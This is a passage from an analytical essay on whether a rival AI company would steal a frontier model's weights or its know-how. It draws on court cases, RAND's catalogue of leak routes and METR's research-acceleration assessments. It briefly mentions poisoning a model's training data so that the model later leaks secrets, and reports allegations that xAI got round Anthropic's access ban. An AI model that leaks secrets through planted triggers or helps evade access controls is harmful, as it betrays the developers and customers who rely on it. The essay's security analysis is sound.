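In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had recently developed. Descriptions of the design were in print, but Collins found that no laboratory had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had one, and some teams failed despite such contact.

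The builders knew some important things without realizing it, so they had not necessarily been hiding anything. For example, one electrical lead had to be short for the laser to work. Before anyone understood this, people who closely copied a working machine got the length right, while people who worked from a circuit diagram could easily get it wrong.

Training a frontier model seems likely to involve a good deal of tacit knowledge. A document can record the learning rate and the mixture of data, but engineers also have to judge whether a strange jump in the error will pass or ruin a run that costs millions of dollars a day. They may also know that a setting works only because of something else in their software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count tacit knowledge in experts' minds as one form an insight can take.

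The laboratories that Collins studied were building their first laser of this kind, whereas a rival frontier developer has trained many large models and has engineers who have seen most of the common failures. It could therefore fill many gaps in another company's recipe by itself. The gaps would be harder to fill in a new field, where nobody outside the original team has experience, and this is also where a secret is likely to be worth most.

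Reasoning models may be a recent example of an idea that spread faster than the skill needed to use it. Amodei told CFR in March 2025 that OpenAI was first to make the innovations behind them and that others, including Anthropic, had also made them, all within about six months. But in a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that the two companies sped up at different times. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on Epoch AI's capability index in mid-to-late 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes, and that Anthropic reached that scale later.

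If so, a capable rival had the basic idea within months but needed about another year to get its full benefit. An engineer who had already done the work at OpenAI could have been worth a lot to the rival in that year. But the evidence is only a pattern in sparse, noisy scores, and many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research.

### How long before everyone knows?

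A rival has little reason to steal a method that it will read about next month. The best evidence that methods lose their value quickly is how fast other companies catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training computation so far. It estimates that the computation needed to reach an existing level falls by a factor of perhaps 16 to 60 each year. At those rates it halves every two or three months, much faster than Ho and colleagues estimate.

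Part of the difference may be that following is easier than leading. Once a model exists, competitors know that its level of performance is attainable. They can study its behaviour, train on its outputs and hire people who worked on it. Rapid catch-up is therefore weak evidence that companies rediscover each other's methods independently, because leaks and recruitment would produce the same trend. It does show that a company with a secret method should not expect to keep a large lead for long, however competitors learn it.

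Epoch AI has tested rediscovery more directly, though with AI models in place of rival companies. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), frontier models had to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, but the models being tested had never seen it. These models could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement in performance.

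Two newer models with prior knowledge of SDPO did better but still did not fully solve the task. This fits the idea that knowing about a method is not enough to make it work, although the models' generally limited research ability could also explain the result.

The result is some evidence that good training methods are hard to find even for a system that knows most of the published literature. It is much weaker evidence about a frontier company, which has hundreds of experienced researchers and can spend thousands of times as much on experiments. One method is also a very small sample. And since SDPO's inventors published it, a rival could have learned it by reading the paper. A rival would need to steal only unpublished methods, and outsiders can't easily measure how long those stay secret.

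Companies' behaviour hints at what they think such information is worth. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusual access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that could help other developers move faster. Some of these details were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

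These redactions are better evidence than a general statement that secrecy matters, because they made it harder for readers to check an assessment that Anthropic had invited. But a company may redact more than necessary when it can't tell which details a competitor would find useful, and it may also redact to avoid embarrassment. The redactions show that Anthropic expected rivals to benefit from some of this know-how, but not how much they would benefit.

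Anthropic and OpenAI have been more willing to disclose results than methods. When OpenAI published its pretraining figures in November, its chief scientist wrote that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*), but he judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic's chief science officer released his company's curve less than two weeks later, remarking that AI companies rarely share such data (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). These curves would help a competitor plan its own spending and releases by showing how quickly OpenAI and Anthropic are improving, but they don't reveal which changes to training produced the improvement.

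## What have rivals and their recruits been found or alleged to take?

In public cases, people have taken, or allegedly taken, code, technical documents and confidential conversations from AI developers. Nobody has publicly shown that a competing company took a developer's weights. This fits the argument that rivals would target know-how, but supports it less than it seems to, because most of the accused are individuals, some with ties abroad, and a rival that kept a stolen model to itself would probably never be publicly accused.

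### How know-how gets out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six of the 44 routes in RAND's catalogue for insights: information from former employees, elicitation (drawing someone out in conversation), surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. All except data poisoning can work without anyone breaking into a computer.

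Hiring is the most ordinary way to get a rival's know-how. An engineer who changes companies brings whatever they remember. Several people from the same team can bring much more, because each knows a different part of the work, and together they may be able to reconstruct a method that none of them could have explained alone.

Some people also keep files when they leave. They may want a sample of their work, forget to clear out a personal cloud account, or plan to use the files in their next job.

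A competitor can learn from people it never hires. Asked a normal interview question, such as what was the hardest problem they solved last year, a candidate might explain how their team stopped its training runs from failing. A company that interviewed ten people from one competitor could piece together a good part of that competitor's roadmap. RAND's catalogue also includes candidate placement, which means getting someone who works for you hired by the target.

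Other leaks happen without anyone changing jobs or applying for one. The experts RAND consulted worried about employees who reveal information in casual conversations, at conferences or at social events, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that technical controls alone can't prevent this. AI researchers also work at home, in shared offices and while travelling, where a stranger can see a screen more easily than in a guarded building.

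Suppliers learn secrets through their work. A company that writes training examples for an AI developer has to know which skills the developer wants to improve, and it may work for several competitors at once. Another supplier risk is tampering with open-source software that developers build into their own systems. The experts rated this highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability, but they thought tampering with hardware was much harder for amateurs and lone professionals.

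Finally, an intruder can break into the systems where employees chat, write documents and store code. Far more people need these systems than need to read the weights, so a developer can't lock them down as tightly. The company's own AI tools may add to this risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access could show employees information they aren't authorised to see. An intruder using an ordinary employee's account could presumably get the same information.

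The panel's view that human sources are the most serious threat is based on the judgements of only 20 experts. Ten attended RAND's workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. They answered yes or no on whether each route was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point score. If 14 of 20 randomly chosen specialists had said yes, the share among all specialists could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because the experts were invited, not randomly chosen.

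### Six cases

Four of the six cases below began after the workshop, so they are a modest check on the panel's judgement. None of those four involved an outsider hacking into a developer's systems.

| Case | Who | What they took or allegedly took | How it came to light | Outcome so far | Weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Li, 2025 | Engineer who planned to join OpenAI | Source code (alleged) | xAI confronted him soon after he left | Restraining order; he denies wrongdoing | None reported |
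| xAI v. OpenAI, 2025–26 | Competitor that eight xAI employees left to join | Source code and other secrets (alleged) | Several people left at about the same time | Judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 | None reported |
| United States v. Ding, 2024–26 | Google engineer with secret ties to Chinese companies | Files on AI chips and data-centre software | Google checked his activity after hearing about his startup | Jury convicted him in January 2026 | No |
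| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Hacker | Staff discussions of AI designs | Newspaper report in 2024 | No known charges | No |
| Scale AI's customers, 2025 | Supplier part-owned by Meta | Nothing that anyone has alleged | Meta announced its investment | Large customers cut back or left | No |
| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI engineer | Conversations, photographs and uploads of confidential files (alleged) | OpenAI staff found the device | On bond, facing a criminal charge | OpenAI saw no sign of it |

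Of these cases, the dispute over Xuechen Li is the closest to the situation the argument describes, in which an engineer leaves one American developer for another. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Li, one of its first engineers, on 28 August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges breach of his confidentiality agreement, trade-secret misappropriation, violation of a California computer-access law, and fraud. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleges that he quit three days after selling about $7 million of its shares and later admitted in writing to stealing secrets.

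According to xAI's account in PPC Land, Li deleted his browser history and system logs, then renamed and compressed files before uploading them to a personal system. xAI also says he made his admission in mid-August, at meetings his criminal defence lawyer attended. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that xAI accused him of taking its "entire code base".

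These are still allegations, and Konduparty (2026) notes that Li has denied wrongdoing. A criminal investigation makes it harder to learn what happened. The trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler, whose comments Beck Reed Riden reproduce, says that if Li refuses to answer questions in the civil case, xAI can ask the court to hold his silence against him. If he answers, he may help the prosecutors. He therefore has good reason to say little, and the public may have to wait for the criminal case to learn what he took and why.

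xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed that suit on 24 February 2026. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports, she wrote that xAI had identified eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. xAI tried again, and on 15 June she dismissed the new version because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate its secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). This time she did not let xAI amend its complaint.

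The judge found that xAI had not made a plausible case against its competitor, but she left open whether some of the people who moved had taken secrets with them. heise online's *No plausible claim* quotes her as writing in February that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees". Apple's 2026 suit against OpenAI also concerns people who changed employers, but it is about consumer hardware, so it shows only that companies see hiring as a way for secrets to leak.

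The case against Linwei Ding has gone furthest. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced his indictment on four counts of stealing trade secrets from Google. Prosecutors said he had moved confidential files from Google's network to a personal account while secretly working for two technology companies in China. Google examined his activity after learning that he had presented himself in China as the head of a startup. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

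Ding's files described the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models. They contained no finished model, and a company would have needed a lot of money and hardware to use them. His conviction is good evidence that someone with access to a leading developer's internal documents thought its engineering know-how was worth stealing. It is much weaker evidence about rivals, because the companies he meant to help were in China and had little that an American court could seize.

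In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because no customer information had been stolen and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The forum may have been easier to enter than the systems that held the models, so the theft doesn't show that the hacker preferred know-how to model weights.

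Scale AI supplied several AI developers with human-produced examples and ratings for training models. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale and hired its chief executive. Reuters then reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and that developers feared Meta would learn about their research priorities and plans. OpenAI also reduced its work with Scale, although it said it had begun doing so before the deal. Changing suppliers costs money and delays projects, so Google's reported decision is some evidence that the company took the risk of exposing its plans seriously. It isn't evidence that Meta bought the stake to get that information, and nobody is known to have stolen anything.

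### A recorder behind the television

In the most recent case, on 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room where people often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted.

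On 9 October, police arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the evidence in the criminal complaint. Security cameras recorded him about six times near the conference room where the device was found, though he had no authority to use the room. OpenAI then added a camera inside, which filmed him entering and checking behind the television. He had also used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars, and he left a bag containing a second recorder in another room.

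OpenAI said at the time that it had no indication the employee had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors later alleged he had also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. The charge announced in October was for intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which prosecutors can prove without showing that anyone used what he recorded.

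The complaint did not explain why he wanted the recordings. In a later filing, prosecutors alleged that he had often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for a planned AI project (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026, citing WIRED's reporting). A judge ordered him held on 19 October, but he was free on bond by 25 November, and his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

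If the allegations are true, somebody took a serious personal risk to hear executives talk, using a device that could not have captured a weight file. A recording from that room could have revealed what OpenAI planned to build and which research it considered important, the kind of information a competitor would want if the argument is right. But the alleged recruiter was connected to a foreign state, which has less to fear from American courts than a rival firm does and might well want the weights too.

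### Leaked weights

Weights have also leaked from AI companies, though in the best-known cases the leakers gave them away. Meta began offering Llama to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Nobody has publicly identified that person, who probably had approved access or knew someone who did.

Miqu-70B, the Mistral model that Zhu and colleagues traced to Llama 2, appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an overenthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model, and Mistral had put a watermark in it.

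A competitor hoping to profit from either model would have had no reason to publish it, since publishing it let everyone else use it too. Both leaks also began outside the developer's offices, after the developer had given copies to other people. The owner of a closed model has little need to do that.

The October 2022 break-in at NovelAI, a small company that sells story-writing and image-making tools, is a closer parallel to theft by a rival. Hackers got into its code repositories, and its private image model and source code soon appeared online. They took weights and code together, as Banerjee expects a capable attacker to do. But they too gave the model away, so there is no sign that a competitor sent them.

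### What the missing cases could hide

The public cases can't be a fair sample of what rivals take, because a company can sue only if it notices the theft and has someone it can risk accusing. A former employee is the easiest to accuse, because the company knows who they are, holds their signed confidentiality agreement and can search the logs of their work laptop.

Suing the competitor that hired them is much harder. After the first dismissal, xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence against OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Judge Lin refused because xAI should have investigated the facts before suing. Yet the best evidence of what a competitor did with a secret is usually in the competitor's own files, which the secret's owner can't demand until its suit survives dismissal. This makes it less surprising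 that no court has ruled that one American frontier developer stole another's weights. xAI's suit failed to win such a ruling even about source code.

Some companies may also sue for reasons beyond recovering secrets. OpenAI called xAI's request for more time an attempt to "bully" former employees, and a company could hope that suing one engineer would discourage others from leaving. Criminal cases are biased in a different way because prosecutors and the FBI take a particular interest in foreign governments, so the people they charge are more likely to have foreign ties than a typical engineer who takes a competitor's documents home. Counting lawsuits and prosecutions is therefore a poor way to estimate how common each kind of theft is.

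Most transfers of know-how are probably as invisible as Daniel's advice to his new colleagues. Remembered know-how and privately used weights are both missing from the public record, so comparing known cases can't show which is stolen more often.

A simple calculation shows how much the silence about stolen weights is worth. Suppose that rivals have stolen a developer's weights n times, and that each theft has an independent chance d of becoming public. The chance that nobody has heard of any of them is

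P = (1 − d)^n

| Chance that a theft becomes public | After 2 thefts | After 5 thefts | After 20 thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | About 1 in a million |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 1% |
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 36% |

If half of rivals' thefts of model weights came to light, the lack of known cases would be good evidence that there had been fewer than five. If only one in 20 did, there could easily have been several. The chance of discovery might be fairly high if the rival sold access to the stolen model and much lower if only its own researchers used it, but no one has the data to estimate either figure.

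Rivals have also had few opportunities to steal a model. If, to take invented figures, eight companies had been able to use a competitor's frontier model for four years, and each had a 5 percent chance of stealing one in any year, the expected number of thefts would be 1.6 and the chance of none would be 19 percent. A young industry with a handful of competitors could therefore have a clean record even if every theft became public and the law deterred nobody.

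The silence is therefore moderate evidence that rivals don't sell access to stolen frontier models, but very weak evidence that they don't use them in private. It also doesn't show why a rival would have left the weights alone. The rival might have feared exposure, as argued, found the servers too well defended, or had a model of its own that was nearly as good.

Far more people can reach know-how than weights, which also complicates the comparison. Suppose 2,000 people can reach valuable know-how, 50 can reach the weights, and each is equally likely to take whatever they can reach. There would be 40 thefts of know-how for every theft of weights, even though no thief preferred know-how. The public cases are therefore better evidence for the premise that know-how is easier to get than for the claim that a rival would choose it.

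A better test would be the choice made by someone who could have taken either know-how or weights to a competitor. Li, an early engineer at xAI who allegedly took its code on his way to OpenAI, might be such a person. If he could also have copied the weights of Grok, xAI's main model, but didn't, his choice would be unusually direct evidence of what a recruit thinks a rival wants. Nobody has established that he had that access, and one engineer's choice would still not show what OpenAI wanted from him.

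## Could a rival profit from stolen weights in secret?

The strongest objection to the argument is that a rival could run a stolen model only for its own staff, leaving the owner nothing to query or inspect. The rival would earn nothing from customers, but open models and falling prices would soon have cut into those earnings anyway. It could still profit if the private copy made its own models much better.

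### What a private copy adds to paid access

A company that can buy access to a competitor's model already gets much of what a thief would get, but competitors often can't buy access. In January 2026, xAI engineers found that Anthropic's models had stopped responding in Cursor, the coding tool they used to access them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports a memo in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that, according to Cursor, this was a new Anthropic policy for "all its major competitors". Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* quotes Wu as expecting "a hit on productivity". Anthropic had also revoked OpenAI's access in the summer of 2025, according to The State of AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes such bans as common among AI developers.

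So a rival's real alternative to using stolen weights may be to use its own weaker model, or to reach the stronger one through a disguised account. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) reports allegations that xAI got around the January cutoff through personal accounts and another coding service. If the allegations are true, xAI thought Claude's answers were worth some trouble to get, and got them without taking the weights.

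A private copy would be more useful than an API for training a rival's own model. Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An API customer usually sees only the chosen token, or at most the probabilities of a few leading candidates. If the model gives one token a probability of 60 percent, a customer would have to ask the same question about 2,400 times to estimate that probability with a standard error of one percentage point. Someone with the weights can get the exact probability of every token from a single calculation.

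A rival could then train its own model to match the whole set of probabilities at each step. The usual measure of the mismatch is

D = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D is zero only when the two agree on every token. The student learns more from each example this way than from a single chosen word. But the method works directly only if both models split text into the same tokens, and competing developers generally use different vocabularies, so the rival would have to translate between them and lose some of the detail.

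The hidden reasoning is probably more useful to a rival than the probabilities. Developers now conceal much of the reasoning that their models write before answering, but a rival running a stolen copy on its own machines could read all of it. This reasoning is the most important training material for a reasoning model that a customer can't get from the developer.

The copy could also grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Suppose a rival wanted 100 million grades, each using 5,000 tokens. They would cost $5 million through an API at $10 per million tokens, or $2 million in-house at $4 per million. The $3 million saving would mean little to a frontier developer, but no provider could close the rival's account halfway through a training run, and no terms of service would forbid using the grades to build a competitor.

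The rival would learn little from studying the file beyond the architecture. Banerjee does note in a footnote that a thief could try to work out from the weights how the owner developed the model, and a reader of his post suggested recovering some of the training data. The rival could also use the model's size to estimate roughly what the owner pays to serve it, which would help the rival set prices. A few engineers could do all of this in several weeks and then delete the file.

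### A stolen researcher

The most valuable private use of a stolen model may be AI research. A rival wouldn't want to paste its unpublished methods into a competitor's service, where the competitor might see them. But it could give its code, failed experiments and plans to a stolen model running on its own machines, and run as many copies as it had chips for.

Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has a future model, GPT-8, that it uses only internally and that makes AI research five times as fast. A thief could use the model to speed up its own research by the same amount. He thinks this would make it much easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader, and he doubts that an unreleased model would be as valuable to steal if it didn't speed up research. A rival company would have another reason to steal the model, since it couldn't buy access to it.

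Such multipliers were speculative in 2024, when Nevo gave his reasons for protecting weights first. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives the best public evidence of their size. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

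The estimate is rough. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add METR's caveat that the acceleration might be limited to tasks a computer can grade. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. A stolen model would therefore make the rival's researchers more productive without replacing them.

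Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling the work of each researcher, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power and better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause. Finding methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times. Because ideas also get harder to find, she estimates that labour must rise roughly tenfold, but says that substantially more or less is plausible. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal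 models.

A rival has AI researchers of its own, however, and what matters to it is how much better the stolen one is. A simplified version of Cotra's reasoning gives an idea of the difference. Suppose that before AI helped, half of all progress came from computing power and half from better methods. If a model multiplies researchers' labour by u, the overall pace becomes

pace = 0.5 + 0.5√u

with 1 as the old pace. A fivefold gain in labour makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, so it matters a lot whether Banerjee's "5x" refers to labour or to research as a whole. The table assumes that the stolen model multiplies labour by ten and that the rival uses it for six months.

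| What the rival's own model multiplies labour by | Pace with its own model | Pace with the stolen model | Extra progress in six months, at the rival's own pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 1.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 months |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.3 months |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 months |
| 8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2 weeks |

These figures probably overstate what the thief would gain. They assume that its own model doesn't improve for six months, that it has spare chips and that its staff use the stolen model as well as Anthropic's staff use theirs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford's remark that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. Stealing the weights wouldn't give a rival that computing power.

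A close competitor would gain weeks, and a company well behind would gain months. The gain would also outlast sales revenue, since the rival would keep any methods the model helped to find. The best model to steal would be an internal one. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are added to the graph alongside public ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

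### Habryka and Hodak on whether it would pay

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, has argued that a large American company might consider such a theft. In a November 2025 post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), he pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres. He argued that if a senior executive at one of them gave the order, a competent team could extract the weights from a machine it physically controlled without too much difficulty, though at great risk to the company's business and reputation. The post was mainly about whether this vulnerability broke Anthropic's security policy.

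In the discussion that followed, Habryka guessed a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of the job. He gave about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year, or about 2 percent each if split evenly. That year has passed without a public case, which was the most likely outcome even if he was right. An Anthropic employee replied that such teams probably didn't exist and that executives were unlikely to agree to the plan, at least until AI was far more capable.

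Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, dismissed the idea in a Twitter exchange with Habryka, writing that the danger to Microsoft's market value far exceeded any possible gain. Habryka answered that this depended on the chance of exposure. In his example, 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best frontier model, stealing Anthropic's weights would raise the company's chance of having that model by 10 percentage points, and the chance of exposure is 10 percent.

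The expected gain is then 30 percent of 10 percent, or 3 percent of the company's value. The expected cost is 10 percent of whatever exposure would cost. Theft therefore pays if exposure would cost less than 30 percent of the company's value. More generally, with v for the share of value at stake, g for the gain in the chance of having the best model and q for the chance of exposure, the break-even loss is

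L = v × g / q

If exposure also wiped out the gain, the threshold in Habryka's example would fall slightly, to 27 percent. Other numbers change it much more:

| Value that depends on the best model | Gain in the chance of having it | Chance of exposure | Theft pays if exposure costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 points | 10% | 30% of the company |
| 10% | 10 points | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 2 points | 10% | 6% |
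| 30% | 10 points | 50% | 6% |
| 30% | 10 points | 3% | 100% |
| 60% | 20 points | 10% | Even total ruin wouldn't deter it |

The 10-point gain is the most doubtful of Habryka's numbers. Gaining four months on its competitors might make a company 10 points more likely to lead, but gaining two weeks would hardly do so.

For a company worth $3 trillion, 3 percent is $90 billion. Even a $600 million fine on top of $1.2 billion in damages would be less than a thousandth of the company's value, so awards of that size would not deter anyone who believed Habryka's numbers. An owner that traced more of the rival's profit to the theft could win more, but that would be very hard. Most of a $90 billion loss would have to come from customers and partners. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all rent out computers, and a client that learned its host had copied another client's files would have good reason to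 leave.

Hodak mainly replied that executives don't make such decisions by calculating expected value. He wrote that the theft would almost certainly be a felony and would lead to prison for executives, probably a prosecution of the company, and permanent damage to Microsoft. He thought there was about zero chance that Microsoft had a team attacking American companies that were also its customers. The law he cited, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, is civil, but he was right that copying the weights would be a crime.

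The risk of prison makes theft less attractive because the executive who orders it would bear most of the punishment but receive only a small part of the gain. An executive who owns $100 million of the company's shares would gain $3 million from a 3 percent rise, and few people that rich would accept a 10 percent chance of prison for that. Many would also refuse because they think stealing is wrong, which the formula doesn't account for.

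Habryka answered that executives sometimes commit felonies under enough pressure. He also thought a company might find somebody to blame. The two men agreed a theft was unlikely at the time, but Habryka thought it could become an attractive bet within months.

### How many people would have to keep quiet?

Habryka's sum depends heavily on the chance of exposure, and a thief has to worry about its own staff. Nevo's calculation for an owner's employees applies just as well to the thief's. If each person who knows where the model came from has the same independent chance of staying silent, these are the chances that all of them do:

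| People who know | 98% confidence in each | 99.5% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 67% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 36% | 78% | 95% |
| 200 | 2% | 37% | 82% |

Habryka's 10 percent chance of exposure would therefore allow about five people at Nevo's 98 percent confidence, or 20 people whom the company trusted much more. Nevo doubted that any chief executive has even 50 employees who merit that much confidence. But he was talking about whether people might steal the weights for money or under threat. Keeping quiet about a theft is easier than committing one, so higher confidence may be reasonable here.

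People's choices about whether to talk aren't independent either. A company would pick loyal staff, and everyone who took part would have something to lose, so silence is more likely than the table shows. But if one person came under investigation, the others might rush to talk first in the hope of lighter treatment, and the secret could come out quickly.

The number of people who must know about the theft depends on how the company uses the model. A handful of engineers could run it and pass its answers to colleagues as synthetic training data. To be worthwhile for research, however, the model would have to work with hundreds of researchers. The company could rename it and call it an internal prototype, but some users would wonder why nobody remembered training it, since a frontier training run occupies thousands of chips that other teams wanted. The engineers who rebuilt its serving software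 would know that they had started without the original code. The model might also give its old name until someone trained it not to.

Whistleblowers, whom federal law protects, are the obvious risk, but ordinary job changes may be a bigger one. If 50 people know about the theft and 15 percent of those remaining leave each year, about 19 will have left after three years, some perhaps for the company that owns the model. Engineers carry know-how between rivals when they change jobs, and they would carry this secret too. The rival has to keep the secret for a long time, because the owner's three years to sue start only when it discovers the theft or reasonably should have.

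Wu's memo to xAI's staff reached a journalist within days. People had less reason to guard it because it described an embarrassment rather than a crime, but the leak still shows how easily internal messages get out. The later allegations about personal accounts surfaced within about five months of the cutoff. In both cases xAI's staff had allegedly been using Claude through other companies' services, which leaves records with outsiders, whereas running a copy of the weights on the rival's own servers would leave none.

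The rival's later products could still reveal the theft. A student model would escape the weight tests and probably the secret triggers, but it might pick up the teacher's turns of phrase or characteristic mistakes. These alone would suggest ordinary distillation, and the owner would search its records for the accounts responsible. If the student had clearly learned a lot from the teacher but the owner found no matching traffic, theft would seem more likely. Traces of a model the owner had never released would be even harder to explain without theft.

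Such traces would rarely prove a theft, but they might give an owner enough facts to get a lawsuit past dismissal and into discovery. A stolen model used only to help with research would leave almost no such traces, because nobody can tell from a finished product which assistant helped debug the code.

### The Volkswagen comparison

Habryka compared the scandal such a theft would cause to Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted far more than the law allowed. The company sold them from about 2008 until American regulators exposed the fraud in September 2015. Habryka argued that a large, respected company had committed plain fraud for a smaller prize than the best AI model.

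The case is good evidence against the claim that large companies never take such risks. It also suggests that a secret can last, since engineers and managers kept this one for about seven years, longer than a stolen model would stay useful. Outside researchers eventually exposed it by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. Outsiders could not run such a test on a stolen model that a rival kept in its own data centre.

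The comparison favours Hodak in other ways. Volkswagen's engineers had a specific problem they couldn't solve lawfully at an acceptable cost, whereas a frontier AI company can improve its models by hiring, experimenting and buying more chips. The fraud also grew out of work the engineers were already doing on their own cars. Stealing a model means attacking another company, which may be a customer, so nobody could mistake it for a shortcut in their own work.

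Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days, and the company eventually paid more than 30 billion euros in fines, settlements and other costs. American courts sent two of its employees to prison, but the company survived. In Habryka's example, theft stops being worthwhile at a 30 percent loss, so a scandal of that size would make the theft a slightly bad bet. A company that expected its shares to recover might disagree.

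Volkswagen's fraud also shows why it can be wrong to treat the company as the decision-maker. People under pressure to meet a target can start something that no board would have approved. A research team that had fallen behind might accept a file of stolen weights from a new recruit and tell its managers only that it had found a good source of training data.

### When a rival should take the weights after all

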